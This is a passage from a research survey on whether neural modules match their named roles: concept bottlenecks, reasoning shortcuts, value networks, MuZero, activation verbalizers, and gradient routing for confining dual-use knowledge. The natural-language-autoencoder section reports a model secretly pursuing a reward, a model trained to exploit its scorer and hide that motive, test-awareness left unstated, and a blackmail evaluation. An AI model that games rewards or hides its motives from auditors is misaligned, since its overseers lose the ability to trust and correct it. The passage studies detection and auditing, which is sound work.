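- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concept values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
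- Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing the error of the grade plus λ times the error of the concepts.

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. All three methods put a loss on the concept layer's output, which is the fourth step on the five-step scale. With this loss, the models got only about 3% of the concepts wrong in a second task, which used bird photographs and 112 concepts. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the scores match the true concepts and that people can usefully correct them.

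### How one score can carry other information

A concept score is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose the layer outputs 0.90 for a bone spur in a mild case and 0.99 in a severe case. Both scores correctly round to "yes", but f can also use the exact value to infer severity, which is called leakage.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for it by training arthritis models with only one concept each and comparing them with a model that received the concept's true value. The table shows the typical error in the grade, with the range over the ten concepts.

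| Source of the concepts | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single score was almost as useful as all ten, and much more useful than the true value of its concept, so the score must have carried information about the grade itself. The other two methods stayed much closer to the true values.

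Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg, even with independent training. They warn that such maps may not suit these models. The labels may also explain these results, because Koh's team gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. A model could therefore get the wing pattern right by recognizing the species from any part of the bird.

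Leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept layer to detect handwritten 4s and 5s, using images that contained neither digit. They then froze the layer and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the layer's two scores. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

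The "is 4" score depends on how much an image resembles a 4, and a 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

Two apparent remedies also failed. In a task that depended on three independent concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues labeled two and left a spare output for the third. The spare output did not reliably learn the third concept, and the labeled outputs still carried information about other concepts. Forcing the concept outputs to be uncorrelated did not work either, because uncorrelated numbers can still carry information about each other.

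### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a score leaks and distinguishes two kinds of leakage. A score can carry more information than the true concept does about the answer (concepts-task leakage) or about another concept (interconcept leakage).

Their simplest example has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if either is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the answer contains 0.81 bits of information. The true value of the first concept supplies 0.31 bits. A score for the first concept that distinguished all four combinations would supply all 0.81 bits, 0.50 more than the concept itself. It would also completely reveal the second concept, which the true value of the first does not. When the researchers gave the concept loss a very low weight (λ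 = 0.01), the score for the first concept did become a strong predictor of both the answer and the second concept.

Leakage makes corrections unreliable. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may therefore encode this information in the tumor-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too. The team found that its two leakage measures predict how well models respond to corrections, and do so better than earlier measures.

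*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose score for "young" carried the name of a basketball team and helped classify a person as male.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both of Parisini's measures to four designs. Zero means no leakage.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
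| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information. ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its near-zero result is not a sign of success. Its concept scores contain little other information, but they don't explain the answer. The table comes from one training run of each design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

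Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Models with ordinary scores were still highly accurate, while rounding brought accuracy down to nearly 50%, as expected with irrelevant concepts. But ten yes-or-no outputs can still distinguish 1,024 kinds of input, and Mahinpei's team found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Combining rounding with independent training is safer, because f then trains only on true concept values and can't learn to use hidden signals.

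*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a less drastic remedy. An ordinary concept loss checks that the concept can be predicted from the model's internal representation. The paper's "Minimal" models add a penalty for anything in the representation that can't be predicted from the concept.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network recognizes concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. Designers usually train the network only on the answers, because concept labels are expensive. Although the rules are correct by construction, the network can learn meanings that don't match the concepts' names but lead to the same answers, just as the two modules in a row could split the number six in different ways. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

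The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The network reads them as c1 and c2, and the rule computes c1 XOR c2, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True digits | Correct answer | Network's reading | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
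| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every concept is wrong and every answer is right. The table covers all possible cases, so more data can't help.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, count the shortcuts in this task. If the network sees both images at once, it could learn any of 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four true pairs to readings. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) can each be read as either of those two pairs without changing the answer, and the same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0). So 2⁴ = 16 maps always give the right answer, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If one network reads each image separately, only the correct map and the flip always give the right answer. Replacing XOR with a sum rules out the flip too, because reading 0 + 0 as 1 + 1 changes the sum.

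The general formula is

number of shortcuts = (number of learnable maps α for which rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

where g is a combination of true concepts and α(g) is the network's reading of it. The subtracted 1 is the correct map. A designer can lower the count by changing the rule, adding combinations to the training data, restricting the maps that the network can learn, or adding another loss that wrong maps fail to satisfy.

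Shortcuts are common in practice. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of systems to add two handwritten digits, using every combination of digits. Among networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy, 83–100% had learned a shortcut. None did when the network read each digit separately. The rate was also 0% on a three-bit XOR task, but this result doesn't carry over to two bits, because flipping every bit changes the answer with three bits but not with two.

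Reading digits separately was also not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The table shows the systems' F1 scores for recognizing digits then, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their scores for the sums were 85 or higher even without a remedy.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
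| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digit labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstruction penalty | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all ten digit values about equally, much like a load-balancing loss. The reconstruction penalty requires the network to rebuild the image from its reading, which is hard if it reads two different digits as the same one. Without digit labels, neither penalty worked, except that the entropy penalty raised Logic Tensor Networks to 53.9.

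In one driving task, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly. If engineers reuse this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians. In tests on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

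### When can designers rule shortcuts out?

The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a theorem with three main conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts, and the concepts determine the answer.
- The system can't do equally well by hedging between concept values that lead to different answers.
- The number of shortcuts in the formula above is zero.

Any system that then fits the answers perfectly must also have the right concepts. Real systems never fit perfectly, so a second result covers small errors. It assumes that one network reads k similar objects separately, and that the rule gives a different answer for each value when all k objects have that value. Addition meets the second condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR doesn't. Under these assumptions, the concept error rate is at most proportional to the answer error rate raised to the power 1/k. With two objects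 and 1% of answers wrong, the bound on concept errors is proportional to 10%, so it allows many wrong concepts even when the answers are nearly perfect.

This guarantee also depends on which combinations occur in training. The systems trained on only 16 pairs of digits did addition and read each digit separately, yet learned almost none of the digits.

Designers can check some tasks for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead treats the training answers as constraints and looks for symmetries among them. In its example with four digits, swapping 1 and 2 still satisfies every constraint. According to the overview, the paper's procedure can certify that a set of constraints leaves only the intended meanings. This requires checking more than swaps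 of two values, because a set of constraints might rule out every swap but still allow three values to rotate.

These results assume a fixed rule. If the system also has to learn the rule, it can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule, and there can be far more shortcuts. Training on concept labels may then give the system accurate concepts but not the correct rule.

### What the remedies cost and guarantee

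| Remedy | Main cost | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for intermediate outputs | Labeling, in the worst case for every combination of concepts | Correct concepts, if the labels cover every combination and the network fits them | Scores can still leak |
| More varied tasks or examples | Correct answers for each new task | No shortcuts, if only the intended meanings fit all the answers | The new tasks may share a symmetry with the old ones |
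| Separate processing of each object | A reliable way to isolate the objects | Fewer possible shortcuts | Both digits can still flip in the XOR task |
| Rounding concepts to yes or no | Lower accuracy when the concepts are incomplete | At most one bit per concept | The bit can have the wrong meaning |

A designer who needs outputs that people can trust has to both train with labels and limit what the outputs can express, because these solve different problems. The "is 4" detector was trained with correct labels and still leaked extra information. The flipped digits in the XOR task carry exactly one bit each but are always wrong.

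A designer can reduce the labeling work by labeling only a few typical examples of each concept and having the network classify inputs by their similarity to these. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labeling, provided that the examples of each concept form separate clusters. But neither this method nor full labeling removed all shortcuts in the driving task, partly because the concepts involved in turning left were poorly labeled. Large pretrained models can also supply labels, but they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

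Training on more varied tasks can work very well. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog learned none of the digits from sums and some of them from products (an F1 of 37.6), but nearly all of them (99.8) from both together. But success depends heavily on which tasks and examples are chosen. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the products, 20 and 6, would still allow a wrong reading, because swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. The overview is mistaken in saying that only the correct reading remains. Adding the task of identifying the larger digit would rule out the swap. So would two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, because the first fixes the meaning of 5 and the meanings of the other digits then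 follow.

If no remedy is practical, designers can at least find out which concepts to distrust. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks on the same answers and encourages them to learn different concepts. In the driving task, the networks may disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, whose meaning the rule determines. The method requires no concept labels, and people can then spend a limited labeling budget on the concepts the networks disagree about.

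## Do value, world-model and explanation modules do what they are named for?

Value networks, world models and explanation modules usually do only part of the job they are named for. Unlike most experts in MoE models, each has its own training target (the fourth step on the five-step scale) and often comes close to meeting it. But the target is only a proxy for the job. A value network can score well on the usual checks and still be unable to tell a good reasoning step from a bad one. A module that puts another network's activations into words can get better at meeting its target without making fewer false statements.

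### What a value network is for

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The part that chooses actions is called the policy. A value network estimates the value of a state, which is the total reward the policy will receive on average from that point on. A state may be a robot's posture or the partial solution a language model has written so far.

Training uses these estimates to judge single actions. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is

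A = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the immediate reward and V is the value. Suppose a language model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, and a 70% chance after it writes one more step. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any, that step has an advantage of 0.3, and training makes the model more likely to write it. If the value estimates are wrong, training rewards the wrong steps.

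Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested value networks in simulated robots. In a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the network predicted its training targets accurately, even for states it had not trained on, but its estimates differed from the true values by about 50%.

Both results are possible because the algorithm computes the target by adding an estimated advantage to the value that the previous version of the network gave the state. Suppose a state's true value is 100 and the previous version estimated 40. The estimated advantage might be only 10, because it relies on values for later states that are also too low. The new target is then 50, and a network that outputs 50 has no training error even though its estimate is half the true value.

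In practice, the value network serves to make the gradient less noisy. The algorithm subtracts the estimated value from the reward that followed, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than expected. Ilyas and colleagues compared the network with a much better value function, fitted to five million samples, and with subtracting nothing. The better function reduced the noise far more than the network did. With the roughly 2,000 samples normally used per training update, the network seemed only slightly better than subtracting nothing. Yet agents trained without subtracting a value estimate earned almost ten times less reward. A value network can therefore be very useful even if it estimates value poorly, so an agent's success is weak evidence that its value network is accurate.

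### Can value networks rank reasoning steps?

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested value networks in language models learning to solve mathematics problems. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. In DeepSeekMath 7B, the larger of their two models, most of the value network's estimates on competition problems were wrong at first. By the end of training, 65% were within 0.05 of the true value.

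In the harder ranking test, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network scored the best one highest. For most of training, the network did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

A standard check, explained variance, had not revealed any problem. It measures the share of the variation in results that the estimates account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained value network. But a network can do well on this check without being able to rank steps. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and each next step is either good or bad. One value network outputs the exact chance of success, and another bases its estimates only on how hard the problem is.

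| Partial solution | True chance of success | Estimate from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, good step | 95% | 90% |
| Easy problem, bad step | 85% | 90% |
| Hard problem, good step | 15% | 10% |
| Hard problem, bad step | 5% | 10% |

If all four cases are equally common, the exact chances explain 65% of the variance in the final results, and the estimates based on difficulty explain 64%. The second network therefore scores almost as well on the check, even though it can't tell a good step from a bad one. Real solutions may resemble this example, because Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success.

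More seriously, their value network often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones, and its errors grew as the reasoning went on. The team suspects that the network relied on memorization for the early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later steps.

VinePPO removes the value network and instead estimates the value of each partial solution by having the language model finish it nine times and averaging the results. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, which is unsurprising because the team computed the true values by the same method with more samples. The effect on training is better evidence of their accuracy. Each round of training took up to five times as long, but the models reached the standard method's best accuracy in a third to two thirds of the time. The two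 methods differed only in how they estimated values, so the value network's errors had been slowing the models' learning.

Other popular methods for training language models, such as GRPO, also do without a value network. They compare each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same question. Together with the robot results, this suggests that training needs some standard of comparison, but a value network is only one way to supply it. The ranking test used models that are small by current standards, and larger value networks may do better.

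### Why MuZero's model doesn't predict what the agent will see

A world model predicts the consequences of actions, so that an agent can try out plans before acting. DeepMind's AlphaZero planned its moves in Go, chess and shogi by using the actual rules of each game. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), has to learn a substitute for the rules. It has three parts:

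s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

MuZero's representation function h turns the observations so far into an internal state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a state and an imagined action a, and outputs a reward r and the next internal state. The prediction function f outputs the value v of a state and a policy p, which gives the probability of each action. MuZero can look several moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without interacting with the real game.

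Training compares these imagined steps with a stretch of real play. At each step, the loss adds up three errors:

- The predicted reward should match the real one.
- The predicted policy should match how often MuZero's search tried each action.
- The predicted value should match the real rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

MuZero's loss doesn't require its internal state to resemble the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the central idea of MuZero, which learns only the quantities that matter for planning. Predicting images takes a large network, and much of its capacity goes to details that don't affect the reward. In a driving game with clouds in the background, a model trained to predict images has to learn how the clouds move, while MuZero's model can ignore them.

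Researchers call a model value-equivalent if every policy in a given set has the same value in the model as in the real environment. The choice of policies matters because an agent can't use a model that is accurate only for its current policy to find out that another policy would be better.

### How well does MuZero's model judge unfamiliar plans?

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They used the learned models to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, then carried out the same actions in the real environment.

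The model's predictions were almost exact over short sequences, but the errors grew with every step ahead, even for the agent's own policy. Across all possible sequences of four or eight actions, the model predicted reward less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the cart and landing tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, which are the policies an agent would most need to recognize while planning.

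The team then tested the models in planning. MuZero's search repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c · p · √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this action)

Q is the action's estimated value so far, p is its probability under the policy network, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried action A 15 times and action B once, with estimated values of 0.5 and 0.6. If the policy network gives A a probability of 0.98 and B 0.02, their scores are 0.81 and 0.65, so the search tries A again even though B has the higher estimated value. If both probabilities are set to 0.5 to remove the policy network's influence, the scores are 0.66 and 1.85, so the search tries B.

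| Task | Search without the policy network | Search with the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Worked partly, but much worse than with the real rules | Better than the policy network alone |
| Spacecraft landing | Failed | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Failed | No better than the policy network alone |

Planning improved the agents much more on the first two tasks when it used the real environment instead of the learned model. The policy network therefore seems to have a function beyond the one it is named for: besides proposing good actions, it keeps the search among plans that the model can evaluate. A direct check on the cart task found that the model's errors were smaller when the policy network guided the search.

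To isolate MuZero's learned model, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates at the end of each imagined plan with random play inside the model. This tested the model more harshly than normal use does. The complete agents benefited substantially from planning throughout training, but some of that benefit may come from the value network. The researchers suspect that the learned model contributes mainly by helping the network represent values and policies, and much less by letting it discover new plans.

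The results may not carry over to later versions of MuZero, because the three tasks are simple and have no randomness, and those versions add other training losses. But the results do show that training on a value-equivalence loss doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. MuZero's record in board games doesn't establish that its model is value-equivalent either, because an agent can play very well with a model that is accurate only for play similar to its own.

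### Does a motion stream process only motion?

Some video networks have one stream for still frames and another for motion. The motion stream usually receives optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each point moves between two frames. This restriction on its input is the second step on the five-step scale. If the stream works by analyzing motion, more accurate flow should help it recognize actions.

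*On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition* (2017) found that the overall accuracy of estimated flow was not well correlated with how well the networks recognized actions. Accuracy is usually measured by endpoint error, the distance between the estimated and the true movement. If a point moves three pixels right and four down but is estimated to have stayed still, the error is five pixels. Accuracy for small movements and at the edges of objects mattered more than overall accuracy. According to the paper, flow is useful because it does not depend on appearance. A red shirt and a blue shirt that move in the same way have the same flow.

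The researchers then trained two flow networks further, only to recognize actions. Recognition improved, but the networks' flow output changed, especially inside people's bodies and along their outlines. The modules initially estimated flow, as their name suggests, but end-to-end training moved them away from that function because a different output was more useful for recognition.

Optical flow also reveals the outlines of moving objects, so a motion stream could recognize actions partly by shape. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) offers a way to check whether a stream's units respond to static information, which a single frame contains, or dynamic information, which takes several frames. To find dynamic units, the researchers show a network the same video in two visual styles. If a unit's activations share a lot of information across the two versions,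 it must respond to something other than style. To find static units, they make the same comparison between videos with the same frame content but different dynamics.

A follow-up, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), cites evidence that video networks are considerably biased toward static information, although their tasks seem to be about movement. It also examines units that encode both static and dynamic information. If a stream contains such units, labeling it "motion" or "appearance" would misdescribe part of it.

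### Describing activations in words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. *LatentQA* trains one on activations paired with questions and answers. Researchers know the answers because they control the text. For instance, they can instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record an activation, and ask the verbalizer what the model will talk about. Verbalizers that answer questions are also called activation oracles.

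A correct answer doesn't prove that the verbalizer has found anything inside the model. Suppose it receives an activation from a text about the Eiffel Tower and answers that the tower is in Paris. The activation may have indicated only what the text was about, and the verbalizer may have supplied "Paris" from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether verbalizers convey "privileged" information, which they could learn from the model's activations but not from the text the model was reading.

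On tests that ask for features of a text, a language model that saw only the text did as well as the verbalizers or better. The researchers also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activation, so that a language model could answer from the rebuilt text. If this method works as well as verbalization, the activation contains enough of the text to explain the verbalizer's answers. The first result is mainly a criticism of the tests, because a model can pass them by reading the text alone. They therefore can't show whether a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text from an activation.

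### Training explanations without labels

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

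‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains why the target is reconstruction. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check an explanation directly. They count it as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it.

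This target doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, just as the perception and braking modules in the car example could learn to exchange sums and differences. This seems to have happened in some early runs, where the texts became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team now starts by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and adds a penalty to keep the explanations readable.

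The researchers checked whether the explanations still contained a code, which would be a form of leakage, by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still expect that enough further training would eventually produce a code.

The explanations made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and this rate stayed roughly flat during training even as the target improved. For instance, an explanation for a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage never mentions. The explanations also became less well written.

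### Evidence that the explanations are useful

The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's activations. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took an explanation of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the results to the model's activations, it chose odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so it probably changed something the model used to choose. In another experiment, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in an explanation changed the planned rhyme of a poem, but only about half the time.

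The explanations have also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

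A third use is to detect when a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. The team took explanations at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any explanation referred to a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations (2 of 50, both about designing tests) and more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The share of flagged conversations rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward an awareness of testing and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

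But the method missed some clear cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about being tested in more conversations than the method flagged. Even explanations taken right next to such a remark did not mention testing. The developers therefore recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model recognizes a test.

They also tested the explanations in an audit. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Its training included invented documents about these flaws. An AI auditor that could read the explanations discovered the hidden motive without access to the training data, while one with an older interpretability tool did not find it reliably. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had indirectly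 learned from the invented documents too. It may have supplied some of the answer from its own parameters, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The explanations would still help an auditor, but the result is weaker evidence that they came from the activation.

### How the developers respond

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests with known answers. They use these tests to compare verbalizers, not to show that verbalizers find privileged information. They also saw explanations that quoted the input word for word. They reply that an explanation can't copy a whole training text, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But a verbalizer could still summarize the text.

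On false claims, they advise reading the explanations for general themes. Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though not reliably enough to check single claims. All these checks concern the input text, where people can look up the answer. Nobody has an equivalent check for claims about what the model is planning or has recognized, which are the claims that auditors care about most. (The same gap is central to the problem of the "reporter" in Eliciting Latent Knowledge.)

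The developers think their method has an advantage over activation oracles because researchers don't have to ask it a question. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, already suggests an answer. When the developers trained their own oracles, rewording the questions shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. They attribute part of this to their simple training method.

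Anthropic already uses the explanations when it audits models before release, and its need for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which may make it harder to catch misbehavior by reading what they write. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

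## Can a capability be confined to a chosen part of a network?

Researchers can confine most of a capability to a chosen part of a network, but they can't yet prove that none of it remains elsewhere. They do this by controlling which parameters each training example may change, an approach called localization. It is the most direct attempt to make a module's function match its assigned role, because the designer decides in advance where the learning happens. Deleting the chosen part removes most of the capability, but also makes the rest of the model perform somewhat worse.

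The main motive for confining a capability is to control dual-use knowledge, such as virology, which helps people make both vaccines and weapons. Developers can also delete text about such subjects before training, which is called data filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing. But filters miss some harmful text, and a developer who wants to give vetted users a fully capable model has to train a second one. Switching off groups of experts, as EMO's designers proposed, would avoid the second training run, but a developer can identify those groups only after training.

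### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, an example can change every parameter that helped to produce the output. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the update is

θ_k ← θ_k − η m_k(z) ∂L/∂θ_k

where θ_k is one parameter and z is the example. The mask m_k(z) is 1 if the example may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. The whole network still computes the output, whereas in DEMix each text passes only through its own domain's expert.

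To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud's team used three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained network.
2. Train the network on all the text, but in those layers let labeled examples of the target capability change mainly the extra neurons.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

A small example shows why the repair may be necessary. Suppose a network has two blocks, A to keep and B to delete. Each block has one parameter for general examples and one for target examples. For each kind of example, the network outputs the sum of the two blocks' parameters for that kind. The correct output is 6 for general examples and 4 for target examples, and all four parameters start at 0.

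| Training method | A (general, target) | B (general, target) | Output without B (general, target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Target examples change only B | 3, 0 | 3, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Same, and general examples train with B switched off | 6, 0 | 0, 4 | 6, 0 |

Ordinary training splits everything evenly between blocks A and B, because both receive the same gradients. The second method confines the target to B, but deleting B also halves the general output, because general examples have trained both blocks. The third method solves this by making A produce all of the general output.

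Cloud's team ran into the same problem in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on biology texts by 1.69 and on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. The repair restored the model's general ability. After a further brief retraining on biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology texts, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The method therefore localized some virology knowledge, but much of the initial damage was unselective and temporary.

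### Absorption

Labels are rarely complete. If only half of the target examples in the third method have labels, the labeled examples change only B, and the others change both blocks. B then moves twice as far as A, so B ends at 2.67 and A at 1.33. Deleting B removes two thirds of the target output. Data filtering would delete the labeled half of the examples, and the network would learn the full 4 from the rest.

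Routing does better because B learns some of what A would otherwise learn. Once B handles the target examples well, little error remains for A to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that the labeled examples create useful features in the chosen part, and that these features also help with similar unlabeled examples, so the rest of the network has less need to learn them. In a block with several layers, the effect can reinforce itself. The slope for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the others, as in the network with two modules in a row, so a block that already responds to the target can learn faster from the next target example.

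The team tested this in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up about 20% of the total. When some of these stories had no label, routing was better than filtering at removing the model's ability to predict forest stories. But the model also got worse at predicting other stories, and the more text the team routed, the worse it got. A version with DEMix experts failed unless every forest story had a label, because its forest expert was inactive on unlabeled forest stories and could not learn from them.

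Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud's team routed only the word "California" to a single entry of each token's vector in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This helps when labels cover only part of a dangerous subject. But nothing limits absorption to the dangerous subject, so the chosen part may also take in harmless knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

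### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. Cloud's original method blocked signals as they passed back through the layers, which also disturbed the slopes of parameters in earlier layers. The new version, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all the slopes normally and then cancels the unwanted changes in every layer. It divides the training text into three groups.

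| Text | Parts that compute the output | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | Whole network | Designated part |
| Labeled as general | All except the designated part | All except the designated part |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Whole network |

The designated part was small, with one of the 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer.

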